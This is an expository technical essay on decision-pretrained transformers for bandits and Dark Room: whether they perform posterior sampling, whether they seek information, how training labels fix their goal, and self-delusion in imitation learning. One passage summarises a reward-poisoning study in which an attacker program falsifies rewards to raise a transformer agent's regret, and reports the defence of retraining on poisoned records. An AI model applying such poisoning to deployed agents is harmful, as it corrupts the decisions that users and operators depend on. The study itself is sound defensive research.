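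The models that Lee and colleagues tested depart from these assumptions in two ways. First, the Dark Room and Miniworld models used the original recipe, which leaves out the earlier actions. Lee and colleagues call this a convenient approximation. It makes no difference in bandits, where an episode is a single action. Second, no trained network fits its training distribution exactly. Lee and colleagues justify assuming a perfect fit with a result that the average error shrinks to zero as the number of training examples grows. But that average is over inputs like those in training, whereas the theorem requires a perfect fit on every input, including the records that the model itself creates.

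### Imitating an expert with more information

*Transformers as Decision Makers* proves a more general result that also covers imperfect training. In its framework, the expert that supplies the training actions may know the task $\tau$ and the complete trajectory $D_T$, while the network sees only the part $D_{t-1}$ before the current step and the current state $s_t$. Supervised pretraining then leads the network to imitate

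$$\overline{\text{Alg}}_E(a\mid D_{t-1},s_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Alg}_E(a\mid D_T,\tau)\mid D_{t-1},s_t\right],$$

which is the expert's probability of choosing $a$, averaged over everything the expert may know and the network does not.

In Algorithm Distillation the expert has no extra information, so the average is the expert's own behaviour, and a poor expert produces a poor model. In the DPT the expert is given the task and never explores. In the two-arm example, it always pulls arm 1 in 70% of tasks and always pulls arm 2 in the other 30%. While the record doesn't yet distinguish these tasks, the network predicts a 70/30 mixture of the two arms, and sampling from that mixture produces exploration. The randomness arises because the network lacks information that the expert has, and it fades as the record supplies that information.

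*Transformers as Decision Makers* also constructs a transformer that approximates Thompson sampling in linear bandits. This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

The network needs more training data when its training records differ more from those it will see when it acts. The proof measures this difference with a distribution ratio, which compares how likely the ideal algorithm and the data collector are to make the same choices. If the collector picks among five arms at random and the ideal algorithm pulls the same arm ten times in a row, the ratio is $5^{10}$, or nearly ten million. In the worst case, the ratio grows exponentially with the number of rounds, and the guarantee becomes useless. Collecting the records with a good algorithm lowers the ratio. Lee and colleagues also include datasets concentrated on one arm, which probably lowers it too, because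 a successful model pulls mostly one arm late in a run.

Wang and colleagues propose a more direct remedy. After an initial phase of ordinary training, they generate about two thirds of the training sequences using the network's own actions, still labeling them with the optimal action. The loss still contains no reward, but the network's choices now affect the data it learns from.

The main experimental support for the imitation result is a test with five-armed Bernoulli bandits over 200 rounds. *Transformers as Decision Makers* reports that a network trained on optimal-action labels had about the same regret as Thompson sampling. Both did worse than UCB, which makes the match more informative, because a network that was simply good at bandits would have no reason to fall short in the same way. Other networks in early experiments for the same work performed poorly when the reward distributions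 changed or the runs were longer, while Lee and colleagues found their model robust to changes in noise. How a network behaves outside its training distribution therefore probably depends on details of the training that the theory leaves out.

### How closely trained networks follow the theory

A network can match Thompson sampling's regret without performing posterior sampling, because different action probabilities can earn the same reward. Chen and colleagues therefore tested for two properties that any posterior sampler must have.

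The first concerns which details of a record matter. In a basic Gaussian or Bernoulli bandit, the posterior depends only on how often each arm was pulled and the total reward it produced. Chen and colleagues tested two changes that should not affect a posterior sampler's output. One sorted the entries of a record by reward. The other, used where rewards are not just 0 or 1, replaced each arm's rewards with different ones that had the same total. They compared the DPT's probabilities, averaged over 5,000 new tasks, before and after each change. They did this for several record lengths in Gaussian, Bernoulli and linear bandits, and the DPT failed every test.

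Part of this could be due to the design of Chen and colleagues' network, which receives the position of each entry. Lee and colleagues left positions out, and for the basic bandits they also shuffled the records. But Chen and colleagues repeated the Gaussian tests with a network that cannot respond to order. It necessarily passed the sorting test and still failed when they replaced the rewards.

The failures are extremely unlikely to be due to chance, since even the weakest result had a p-value of about 0.0002. But with 5,000 tasks, a small, consistent difference can produce p-values this low, so they don't show that the errors are large. The altered records are also unlike anything in training, so a network could be close to the posterior on ordinary records and still respond oddly to a list sorted from lowest reward to highest.

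The second property is that a posterior sampler's probabilities must not drift in a predictable direction when it generates its own future results. In the two-arm example, arm 2 starts with probability 0.3, and a pull gives a reward with probability 0.34 averaged over tasks. Arm 2's probability rises to 0.79 after a reward and falls to 0.05 otherwise, so its expected value after the pull is $0.34\times 0.79+0.66\times 0.05$, which is still 0.3, up to rounding.

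The DPT predicts actions but not rewards, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict both. DPT′, which learns to predict the optimal action and its reward, failed every test. This failure is hard to interpret because even a perfect predictor of the best arm's reward would generate too many payouts for arm 2 in the two-arm example. Each time it drew arm 2, it would generate a reward as if arm 2 were the best arm. The probability of arm 2 would then drift upwards even with no prediction error.

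The other variant, GDPT, doesn't have this problem because it predicts the next action and reward in records from a good algorithm such as Thompson sampling. It failed all but two of its tests, even though its regret in Gaussian bandits was close to Thompson sampling's. That is better evidence of a real departure from posterior sampling, but GDPT learns by imitating records rather than from optimal-action labels.

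These results count against reading Theorem 1 as a literal description of trained networks. They are much weaker evidence against the explanation of exploration, which only requires the network to leave some probability on an arm while it could still be the best, and to shift that probability as results come in. Departures from Thompson sampling need not be harmful. Wang and colleagues found that their networks had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling over 100 rounds in a bandit with 20 arms. They attribute this partly to what the networks had learned about the distribution of tasks and partly to greedier choices, which help when little time is left to use new information.

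## Does the model seek information?

An ideal DPT, meaning one that fits its training distribution exactly, does not seek information. It samples actions that might be optimal, and anything it learns from them is a by-product. Seeking information means choosing an action because of what it will reveal, and giving up some immediate reward to do so. Ordinary bandit tasks can't distinguish these two behaviors, because pulling an arm is both the way to earn reward from it and the only way to learn about it. Adding an action that is informative but never optimal can distinguish them, and so can changing how many rounds are left.

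### An arm that reveals the winner

The first test adapts an example from *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014). One of ten ordinary arms, chosen uniformly at random, always pays 1, and the other nine always pay 0. An eleventh arm pays $k/20$ when arm $k$ is the winner, so a payout of 0.35 means the winner is arm 7. It never pays more than 0.5, so it is never the best arm.

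The ideal DPT averages the optimal policies of the possible tasks, and none of them takes arm 11, so for every dataset $D$

$$P(a^{*}=11\mid D)=\sum_{k=1}^{10}P(k\mid D)\cdot 0=0.$$

Posterior sampling therefore has to try the ordinary arms one at a time. Each miss costs 1 and rules out one arm. The number of misses before the winner is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, which gives an average loss of

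$$\frac{0+1+\dots+9}{10}=4.5.$$

Pulling arm 11 once and then the winner forever loses only

$$1-\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{k}{20}=1-0.275=0.725.$$

With 100 ordinary arms, the first loss would grow to 49.5, while the second would stay below 1 however many arms there were.

The DPT never pulls arm 11 itself, although it could use the result if the record contained one. When a record includes a payout of 0.35 from arm 11, the ideal prediction is arm 7 with certainty, and training on records with randomly chosen arms would teach the network to make that prediction.

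Thompson sampling and UCB, two algorithms designed for exploration, would also never pull the revealing arm because, as Russo and Van Roy point out, they choose only actions that have some chance of being optimal. So the DPT's success in matching them on ordinary bandits is not evidence that it seeks information.

Pulling arm 11 is not conclusive evidence either. Its average reward in this version is 0.275, compared with 0.1 for a blind guess, so an agent that cared only about the next reward would choose it too. Lowering the arm's reward to $k/100$ gives a better test, because its average is then 0.055, which is 0.045 less than a guess. Pulling it is now a mistake with one round left but worthwhile with two, since pulling arm 11 and then the winner gives an average total of 1.055, compared with 0.3 for guessing twice.

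Russo and Van Roy's own method, information-directed sampling, passes this stricter version. It chooses actions to minimise

$$\frac{(\text{expected regret this round})^2}{\text{information gained about which action is best}}.$$

A guess has an expected regret of 0.9 and yields 0.47 bits of information on average. Arm 11 has a slightly higher regret of 0.945 but yields all 3.32 bits needed to identify the winner. The ratio of squared regret to information is 1.73 for a guess and 0.27 for arm 11.

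Russo and Van Roy acknowledge that the example is contrived, but the same difficulty can arise in more practical problems. A shop might have to show each customer a page of products without knowing the customer's type. If it knew the type, the best page would contain only products for that type. Posterior sampling therefore always fills the page with products for a single type, even though a mixed page could test several types at once.

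A trained DPT might still occasionally pull arm 11, the revealing arm, because its output layer gives every action at least a tiny probability and because, as Chen and colleagues found, trained networks depart from posterior sampling in other ways. One accidental pull would identify the winning arm. But this would count as information-seeking only if the probability of pulling arm 11 rose when the information was worth more, and nothing in the DPT's loss encourages that.

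### The number of rounds left

Seeking information is only worthwhile if there is time to use it. The Thompson sampling tutorial by Russo and colleagues describes a gambler who plays a machine with many arms while waiting for friends. If they will arrive before he can try every arm, he does better to settle for the best of the first few than to keep trying new ones.

The two-armed problem used earlier to explain exploration, in which arm 2 is the better arm in 30% of tasks, shows where the balance changes. This table gives the average total reward from two plans:

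| Rounds left | Arm 1 every time | Arm 2 first, then whichever arm has the higher expected payout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.11 |

An agent that accounted for the value of information would start with arm 1 if it had one or two rounds left and with arm 2 if it had three or more. The ideal DPT gives arm 2 a probability of 0.3 in every row, so it explores too much in the last round and too little when many rounds remain.

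Lee and colleagues don't tell the network how many rounds or episodes remain. The best prediction would ignore that count anyway, because the label is the best arm for the task whether one round remains or a thousand. But the optimal policy may depend on the step within an episode, which can be part of the state.

The resulting behaviour can be very wasteful when there are many arms. Suppose there are 1,000, each with a fixed payout between 0 and 1. Twenty pulls will probably turn up an arm that pays more than 0.9. But an arm that pays 0.95 is almost certainly not the best of the thousand, so a posterior sampler will almost never go back to it. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) describes this problem and proposes sampling from the posterior over good-enough actions instead of over the best action. A DPT could presumably learn to do the same if its labels marked a good-enough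 arm.

Information-directed sampling fails the horizon test too. Its choice depends on the posterior but not on the round, so it would give up reward to pull the revealing arm even in the last round, when the information is useless. Russo and Van Roy designed it for long horizons, where this matters little.

### Bayes-optimal behaviour

A Bayes-optimal policy passes both tests by definition. It earns the highest possible expected total reward given the posterior and the time left. If $b$ is the posterior and $n$ the number of rounds left, its expected reward satisfies

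$$V_n(b)=\max_a\Big(r(b,a)+\mathbb{E}\big[V_{n-1}(b')\mid b,a\big]\Big),\qquad V_0=0.$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the expected reward from action $a$ in this round, and $b'$ is the posterior after observing the result. The second term includes the value of information, because a more informative result allows better choices later, but the DPT's loss has no such term.

For bandits with independent arms and discounted rewards, the Gittins index theorem gives the Bayes-optimal policy exactly. In more complicated problems, computing that policy is usually infeasible, so simpler rules like Thompson sampling are popular. A network can also be trained on reward across many tasks to approximate it.

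*In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (Russo, Welch and Pacchiano, 2025) trained transformers in this way to find a correct answer with as few queries as possible. The system has two networks. The first predicts the answer from the data so far and is trained with the same kind of loss as the DPT. The second chooses the next query and is trained by reinforcement learning. In the version that can stop when it is confident, each query subtracts 1 from the reward, and stopping earns a reward that grows with the first network's confidence in its answer. Both networks' weights stay fixed on new tasks.

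One experiment is a noisy version of the revealing-arm test. The average payout of a "magic" arm encodes which of the other arms is best, and the system has to discover the code during training. The system needed close to the theoretical minimum number of queries at every noise level tested. It also had lower regret than UCB and Thompson sampling, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because those algorithms started with standard Gaussian assumptions that didn't include the code. But even with the code built in, Thompson sampling would have avoided the magic arm, since that arm is never the best.

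In another experiment, the system had to find a hidden number from answers of "higher" or "lower". With 256 possibilities, it found the number in all 100 test tasks and never needed more than eight queries, the most that binary search needs.

Russo, Welch and Pacchiano also tested their prediction network without the reward-trained network, always pulling the arm it considered most likely to be the best. In bandits without noise, where one pull of each arm is enough to identify the best one, the full system learned to pull every arm once. The prediction-only version did much worse as the number of arms grew. This is good evidence that the reward-trained network supplied the search strategy, although the prediction-only version always took the most probable action, whereas an online DPT samples its actions. Russo and colleagues did not report the prediction-only version's results on the magic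 arm.

The number of steps left matters more directly in an environment from *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, 2026). The agent has to name a hidden target and can first call tools that return noisy clues. Each call uses part of a budget and reduces the reward for a correct answer, and answering ends the episode. The best decision depends on the posterior, the remaining budget and the number of calls left.

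The DPT recipe would fail badly on a task with two equally likely targets and a tool that always identifies the right one but cuts the final reward from 1 to 0.9. Someone who already knew the target would answer immediately, so no training label would be a tool call. An ideal DPT would therefore guess and earn 0.5 on average, although calling the tool first would earn 0.9.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers on reward in this environment, without showing them the correct actions. Different rewards produced different decision policies, and rewarding individual steps can change which behaviour is optimal. For example, a step reward based only on the latest clue can leave out earlier evidence that makes another call unnecessary. Training on reward therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will value information correctly.

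### Labels that contain experiments

Like training on reward, the DPT's loss could produce a model that gathers information, if the labels were different. In the revealing-arm problem, the label could be arm 11 when the record is empty and the winning arm once the record includes arm 11's payout. A network that fitted these labels would pull arm 11 first and then switch to the winner. The original labels can't produce this behavior, because they come from an expert that already knows the winner.

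*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a network could learn to experiment from demonstrations alone. The main environment has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others. The pattern of influences changes in every episode. The agent first has five steps to set variables to 4 or −4 and observe the effects. It then receives a goal, such as making E as large as possible, and has to choose the best variable to set.

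The demonstrations came from an expert that set each variable once, worked out the influences and then took the best action for the goal. The agent, a transformer, learned only to predict the expert's actions. It never acted during training, and its loss contained no reward. The training data covered 1,277 patterns of influence, but D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. In the hardest test, setting D was the best way to increase E.

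The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's much more closely than simpler rules, such as repeating whichever experiment had produced the highest value of E. It also depended on its experiments, since its performance dropped sharply when Lampinen and colleagues removed the experimental phase from training and testing, or let the agent only watch the variables change by themselves. The agent generalised less well when the training data had only 428 patterns, and it did poorly with 195.

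This experiment is weaker evidence of information-seeking than it might seem. The expert's experiments follow a nearly fixed routine, which the agent can copy without estimating what each one will reveal. The agent also gives up no reward by experimenting, because it earns rewards only in the second phase. A further experiment required more flexibility. It had ten variables, only five of which mattered in each episode, and a cue identified those five. The agent learned to test each relevant variable once and no others, even for combinations that were absent from training, but it still relied on the cue to determine what to investigate.

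In another environment, the expert's strategy comes closer to responding to results. The agent moves around a room of objects that differ in colour, shape and texture, and one of these features secretly determines which object earns a reward. The agent can make an object unique in one feature and then pick an object to see whether that feature matters. The expert stops experimenting once it finds the right feature. The trained agent performed well on new combinations of features and on harder arrangements than any in its training data.

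During training on these tasks, the agent also had to predict short texts that explained the results, such as a statement that shape was the correct feature. Without these explanations, it learned and generalised less well. They made an even bigger difference in a related task where the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the rewards could not show which feature mattered. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and the same was true for colour and texture. The explanations were extra labels containing information that the actions and rewards lacked.

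Lampinen and colleagues also got a 70-billion-parameter language model to apply the strategy to a feature that was never the correct one in its four examples, but only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning. They are cautious about how far their results extend because the patterns of influence were small and contained no loops, and the agents had few possible experiments to choose from. They expect training that includes interaction to produce more robust strategies than passive training, and still consider misleading correlations in the data a serious problem.

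Demonstrations could in principle also teach a model to pass the horizon test. The expert would have to explore less when few rounds remained, and the network's input would have to include the number of rounds left. The network would then reproduce the expert's trade-off between information and reward, even though its loss has no reward term. But this requires first building an expert that makes the trade-off well, whereas producing the DPT's labels requires only knowing the best action in each training task.

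## Where does the model's goal come from?

A DPT's goal comes from its labels. If experimenters keep the network, the records and the loss the same but label each bandit with its worst arm, an ideal DPT will explore until it finds the worst arm and then stay with it. It uses the rewards in the record only as evidence about which action is the labeled one.

### Three labels for the same bandit

Suppose every task has three arms that give a reward with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, arranged in random order. Three experimenters train identical networks on identical records, but one uses the best arm as the training label, one the second-best and one the worst.

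Now imagine pulling arm 1 once in each of 300 such tasks. It is the best arm in 100 of them and produces 90 payouts there. It produces 50 payouts in the 100 tasks where it is second-best and 10 in the 100 where it is worst. So after one payout, the probability that arm 1 is the best arm is 90/150, or 0.60, and the probability that it is the worst is 10/150, or 0.07. The table shows how likely each ideal network is to choose arm 1 next if the program samples from its probabilities:

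| Results from arm 1 so far | Best-arm labels | Second-best labels | Worst-arm labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One payout | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| Two payouts | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| One payout and one failure | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| One failure | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Two failures | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

All three networks start by choosing arms at random, adjust their choices to the payouts they see, and eventually settle on one arm. Average payouts approach 0.9 for the best-arm network, 0.5 for the second-best-arm network and 0.1 for the worst-arm network. A payout from arm 1 makes the best-arm network more likely to choose it again and the worst-arm network less likely to. A single payout gives the second-best-arm network no evidence for or against arm 1, but a mix of payouts and misses makes arm 1 its most likely choice.

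The worst-arm network earns very low payouts, but it finds failures exactly as well as the best-arm network finds payouts, because the two problems are the same with payouts and failures swapped. It explores just as well but ends up at a different arm.

Some labels make exploration harder. Suppose arm A always pays out with probability 0.6 and arm B with 0.4, while arm C has 0.9 in half of the tasks and 0.1 in the other half. The second-best arm is A when C is good and B when C is bad, so it is never C. An ideal network trained on second-best labels would choose randomly between A and B forever and never learn whether C is good. With best-arm labels, it would pull C half the time at first and soon learn this. Sampling from the predictions therefore works well with best-arm labels partly because pulling an arm that might be the best is a good way to test whether it is.

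### Reward as evidence

With any labelling rule $\ell$ in place of the optimal policy, the ideal prediction is still an average over the possible tasks:

$$P(a\mid s,D)=\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid D)\,\ell_{\tau}(a\mid s),$$

where $\ell_\tau(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the rule marks action $a$ in task $\tau$. Changing the labels changes only $\ell$. The rewards affect only the posterior $P(\tau\mid D)$, as do the recorded next states.

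A high reward affects the model's predictions only because it is more likely in some tasks than in others. If the experimenters wrote every payout as 0 and every failure as 1, both in training and in use, the ideal predictions would stay the same.

Lee and colleagues' proof that an ideal DPT matches posterior sampling also works for labels other than the best action, because it requires the labelling policy to depend only on the task and the state, not to be optimal. With worst-action labels, an ideal DPT would act as if it sampled a task from the posterior and then took the worst action for that task in each state, and only the guarantee of low regret would be lost.

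Many equally short paths lead to most goals in Dark Room, and they all earn the same reward, so the labels determine which one the model learns to take. The labels always follow the path that reaches the goal's row first, so an ideal DPT that has located the goal takes that path every time.

Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2025), in *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, separated rewards from labels more directly. They used the same kind of five-armed bandit as Lee and colleagues, but in about 40% of rounds a second program, the attacker, falsified the reward the network received. It added a fixed amount for each arm, and had learned to choose amounts that would lower the network's true reward. They then continued training the DPT on falsified records, but the label was still the truly best arm.

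Against an attacker aimed at the original DPT, the original model's regret over 500 rounds rose from 11.5 to 59.4, while the retrained model's was 24.8. A system that only pursued high recorded rewards would have remained vulnerable to the attack, so the new training had changed what the model inferred from the same rewards. But most of the recorded rewards were true, and the model still needed them to find the best arm. Sasnauskas and colleagues suggest that it performs posterior sampling with a "corrected" posterior that accounts for the falsification, though they have not proved this.

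They also ran a partial version of the label swap, replacing a random 30% of the labels with the second-best arm. Regret without an attacker rose from 13.0 to 25.9. An ideal predictor fitted to these labels would pull the second-best arm 30% of the time even once it knew how the arms ranked. The top two of five arms differ by 1/6 on average, so over 500 rounds this would add about 25 to the regret. The actual increase was about half that, possibly because the altered labels were introduced only in the later stage of training, after the network had learned from correct ones. The rise in regret fits the argument, but a full swap to worst-arm labels would be a cleaner test, and neither Lee and colleagues nor Sasnauskas and colleagues ran one.

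### A goal or an association?

The labels determine what the ideal network does with records like those in training, but not which rule a real network learns. The only rewards in Dark Room are 0 and 1, so a network could fit every label by heading either for the square with the highest reward or for any square where the reward was not 0. These two rules could lead to different behavior only in a new situation.

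One such situation is a reversed reward, where the goal square gives −1 and every other square still gives 0. A network that had learned to seek the highest reward would avoid the goal square, while one that had learned to seek any reward other than 0 would walk there and stay. The ideal predictor has no defined output here, because its posterior is undefined after a reward that is impossible in every training task.

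Reversal is less informative in the three-armed bandit. Swapping payouts and failures from the start turns the arm with probability 0.9 into one with probability 0.1, which is another task from the training distribution. The best-arm and worst-arm networks would find the new best and worst arms, respectively. Lee and colleagues tested new noise levels and new kinds of reward distribution but did not reverse the rewards.

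A second test is to move the goal after the model has found it. Suppose the best-arm network has pulled arm 1 fifty times, with 45 payouts, when arm 1's payout probability drops from 0.9 to 0.1. Going by arm 1's results alone, the ideal predictor needs about 13 more pulls before it assigns equal probability to arm 1 being best and second-best. After 500 earlier pulls with the same success rate, it needs about 130. The delay grows with the record because the ideal predictor treats all the results as coming from one fixed task, so an old payout counts as much as a recent failure. In Dark Room, moving the goal produces a record in which the same square gives a reward of 1 and later 0. No training task could produce such a record, so again the theory doesn't predict what the model will do.

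A network trained on changing tasks, with the currently best action as the label, could learn to discount old results. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, point to some recent work on changing tasks. They also observe that many evaluations test only whether a model can handle new tasks or whether it improves on average as its record grows, and that neither test shows whether it can recover after a change. Lee and colleagues' experiments don't test recovery either, because each task stays fixed while the model works on it.

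### Devaluing the outcome

Psychologists have a test for telling goal-directed behavior from habit. In the version *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and checks whether it still presses the lever when no food follows. The rat should stop if it was pressing to get food and continue if it was pressing out of habit. Rats tend to stop after moderate training but continue after extensive training.

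An ordinary DPT has to fail this test. The test gives no feedback, so the program adds nothing to the record. The network's input stays the same, and so do its probabilities. But this failure isn't good evidence of a habit, because the rat can feel that it is full, while the DPT has no input that reflects the change in value.

A fairer test would separate outcomes from their value. Each arm could produce a red or a blue token, and a separate part of the input could state what each colour is currently worth. The result would depend on the training data. If the values varied during training and the labels marked the arm with the more valuable token, an ideal DPT would switch arms as soon as the stated values changed, without another pull. If red was always worth more during training, a network could fit the labels by choosing the arm that produced red and ignoring the stated values. Such a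 network would keep choosing red after red became worthless.

*Navigation through the complex world* (2023) gives a broader criterion, under which behaviour is goal-directed if it changes after a relevant change in what actions lead to or in the animal's motivation. The scrambled controls in Dark Room provide some evidence that the DPT responds to the first kind of change, since it worked out what each button did and acted accordingly. However, the controls changed only between tasks. The original DPT has nothing that corresponds to a change in motivation.

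In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose studying compulsive behaviour with a devaluation experiment on agents trained on reward. They have not carried out the experiment. One copy of an agent would train briefly and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenters would then devalue the reward and test both copies without feedback. They warn that behaviour alone would reveal little, because an agent can solve such a simple task in many ways. They would therefore also switch off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, if they could isolate it.

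*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a related test on a language-model agent. The agent could reach its goal by either of two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key. An agent indifferent to the key would pick it up about half the time, but this one did so in 67.3% of runs. It also reliably fetched a key when it needed one to open a door, so it could pursue the goal and still be influenced by an object that often goes with goals. A similar test on a DPT would take little compute.

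### Weaker labels

Perfect labels are often unavailable, so Lee and colleagues also tried labels from the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. They trained a PPO agent on each of the 80 Dark Room training tasks for 1,000 episodes, took the records from its experience and used the actions of a PPO-trained policy as labels. The resulting DPT did about as well as the original. A variant that combined PPO labels with random records did slightly worse in some settings.

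This is a fairly mild weakening, because 1,000 episodes are normally enough for PPO to solve a Dark Room task, so the labels were probably close to optimal. But the variant shows more clearly how reward enters the system. PPO adjusted a policy's weights to increase reward, and the DPT then learned from that policy's actions.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, went further and used no optimal labels. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) imitates the actions in mediocre records but gives the better ones more weight. Its loss adds up

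$$-\exp\left(\frac{A(s,a)}{\eta}\right)\log M_\theta(a\mid s,D)$$

over the recorded actions. Here $A(s,a)$ is the advantage, an estimate of how much more reward the action brings than the recorded policy's average in that state. The number $\eta$ controls how strongly the weights favour good actions. With $\eta=1$, the value Dong and colleagues used, an action with an advantage of 1 counts about seven times as much as one with an advantage of −1.

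DIT did slightly worse than DPT on linear bandits and was competitive with it in Dark Room. When the same network is trained on the same records without the weights, it only imitates the records, and Dong and colleagues report that this version did poorly in Dark Room. This is good evidence that the goal comes from the weights, because removing them removes the information about which actions to prefer. DIT is also a weaker example of prediction without reward, because its loss depends on reward through the weights.

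DIT still needs some good behaviour to imitate. For Dark Room, Dong and colleagues mixed optimal actions with random ones, keeping the average reward below 30% of the optimum. They think it very unlikely that a network could infer near-optimal actions from random behaviour alone.

*Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation* (2023) also avoids optimal labels. It builds artificial learning histories from suboptimal policies and trains a transformer on them. The transformer can outperform the best policy in its data. Its goal presumably comes from the order of the behaviour, because a learning history runs from worse actions to better ones and a network can learn to continue the improvement.

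### Is the optimisation borrowed?

A sceptic could say that nothing emerged in the DPT, because whoever computed the labels had already done the optimising. On this view, the DPT pursues reward only because it copies answers from a source that already pursued it, much as a language model might copy the goals of people in its training text.

This objection is right about the goal. An ideal DPT looks for whichever arm the labels mark, so it does not support the claim that prediction by itself creates a preference for reward.

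The objection is much less convincing when applied to exploration. The network tries an arm and switches to another if the first does badly. The labels contain no examples of this behavior, because every label comes from a policy that is given the task's details in advance.

The labellers also solved an easier problem than the network faces. Picking the highest of five known averages takes a few comparisons, while finding the best of five unknown arms from noisy payouts requires deciding which arms to try and how much to trust the results. In the basic bandit and Dark Room experiments, the network's training examples contain the answers but not a method for finding them, because the recorded actions were random.

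The reply shows that a network can acquire adaptive behaviour that none of its labellers displayed. But an ideal DPT does not seek information, so the reply doesn't show that the network discovered exploration as a useful strategy. Besides providing labels, the experimenters chose the distribution of tasks and decided to sample from the predictions.

A DPT could still end up with a goal that nobody supplied if the labels fitted more than one rule, as they do in Dark Room, and the details of training determined which rule the network learned.

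## When does acting on predictions fail, and how far does this model avoid it?

Acting on predictions can fail when a model learns from experts who know something it doesn't. The model may then treat its own guesses as if an informed expert had made them, an error known as self-delusion. A DPT mostly avoids this because the actions in its training records carry no information about the task beyond their results. But its labels still come from an expert who knows the task, so even an ideal DPT can take a gamble that a sensible agent with the same information would refuse.

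### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains self-delusion with a problem called prize-or-frog. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from many records of which box the expert opened and what it contained.

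In every record, the expert opens either box 1 or box 2 and finds the prize there. The model learns to predict both patterns well. It gives each box a probability of 0.5, and once the expert has picked box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

Now suppose the model itself picks box 1 at random, and the program adds this choice to the model's input. The input is now identical to one in which the expert picked box 1, so the model predicts a prize with certainty. The true chance is one half, because the model picked without knowing where the prize was.

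Bayes' rule shows where the error comes from. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the chosen box. If the model treats the choice as the expert's, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1,$$

because the expert picks box 1 with probability 1 if the prize is there and with probability 0 if it isn't. But the model made a random choice, and it would have picked box 1 with probability 0.5 in either case:

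$$P(\theta=1\mid \text{do}(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12.$$

The notation $\text{do}(a)$ comes from the theory of causality. It marks an intervention, an action that somebody set from outside without the knowledge that normally lies behind it. More generally, if $o$ is the result of the action, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid\text{do}(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

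The two updates differ only in the factor $P(a\mid\theta)$, the evidence that an informed expert's choice would provide. An agent can learn about the task from the results of its own actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

Opening the box ends the delusion in this problem, but it can last when results are noisy. Ortega and colleagues give the example of a five-armed bandit whose best arm pays out with probability 0.75 and each of the others with probability 0.25. The expert is imperfect and pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time.

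Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. This failure is three times as likely if arm 3 is not the best, but the expert pulls arm 3 six times as often if it is. An imitator that treats its own pull as the expert's will count both as evidence and double the odds that arm 3 is the best. Its probability for arm 3 then rises from 0.2 to 0.33, when counting only the failure would correctly lower it to 0.08. The imitator therefore becomes more likely to repeat an action that has just failed.

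Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds for each way of updating. When the imitator counted its own actions as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs. In one of these, it pulled that arm 19 times and received five payouts. When it learned only from the results, it ended up mostly pulling the best arm in all three runs. Three runs are too few to measure how often the problem occurs, but these results fit the calculation.

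### Counterfactual teaching

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the agent predicts what the expert would do, samples an action from that prediction, and takes it. The expert, which knows the task, then reveals the action it would have taken at that point. The loss is the negative log of the probability that the agent gave to the expert's action. The training program then discards the expert's action and records only the agent's own action and its result.

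In the prize-or-frog problem, this training would include many cases where the agent opens box 1 and finds the frog. The agent's choices would no longer match the location of the prize, so the network could not learn to treat them as evidence of where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues prove that a network that fits this kind of training perfectly will treat all its own past actions as interventions. It then acts the same way as Thompson sampling.

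The DPT recipe shares the essential features of counterfactual teaching. Each label is the action that an informed policy would take, and the label never enters the record. The actions in the record come from a source that doesn't know the task. The main difference is that the agent chooses those actions in counterfactual teaching, whereas the experimenters choose them for a DPT, often at random. Both methods prevent self-delusion because the recorded actions are independent of the hidden facts.

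Self-delusion is different from the problem of unfamiliar inputs. DAgger, an older imitation learning method, also asks an expert to label situations the learner gets into, because the learner's mistakes can lead to situations that the expert's demonstrations never covered. Ortega and colleagues point out that DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert. Self-delusion persists however accurate the learner is, because a deluded model predicts its training data correctly.

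A DPT also encounters unfamiliar inputs, so Wang and colleagues generated some of the training records with the network's own actions. They also prove that the ideal predictor is the same whatever rule produces the recorded actions, as long as the rule uses only the record. Training on the network's own actions can therefore make a real network more accurate on the records it will encounter, without changing what an ideal DPT does.

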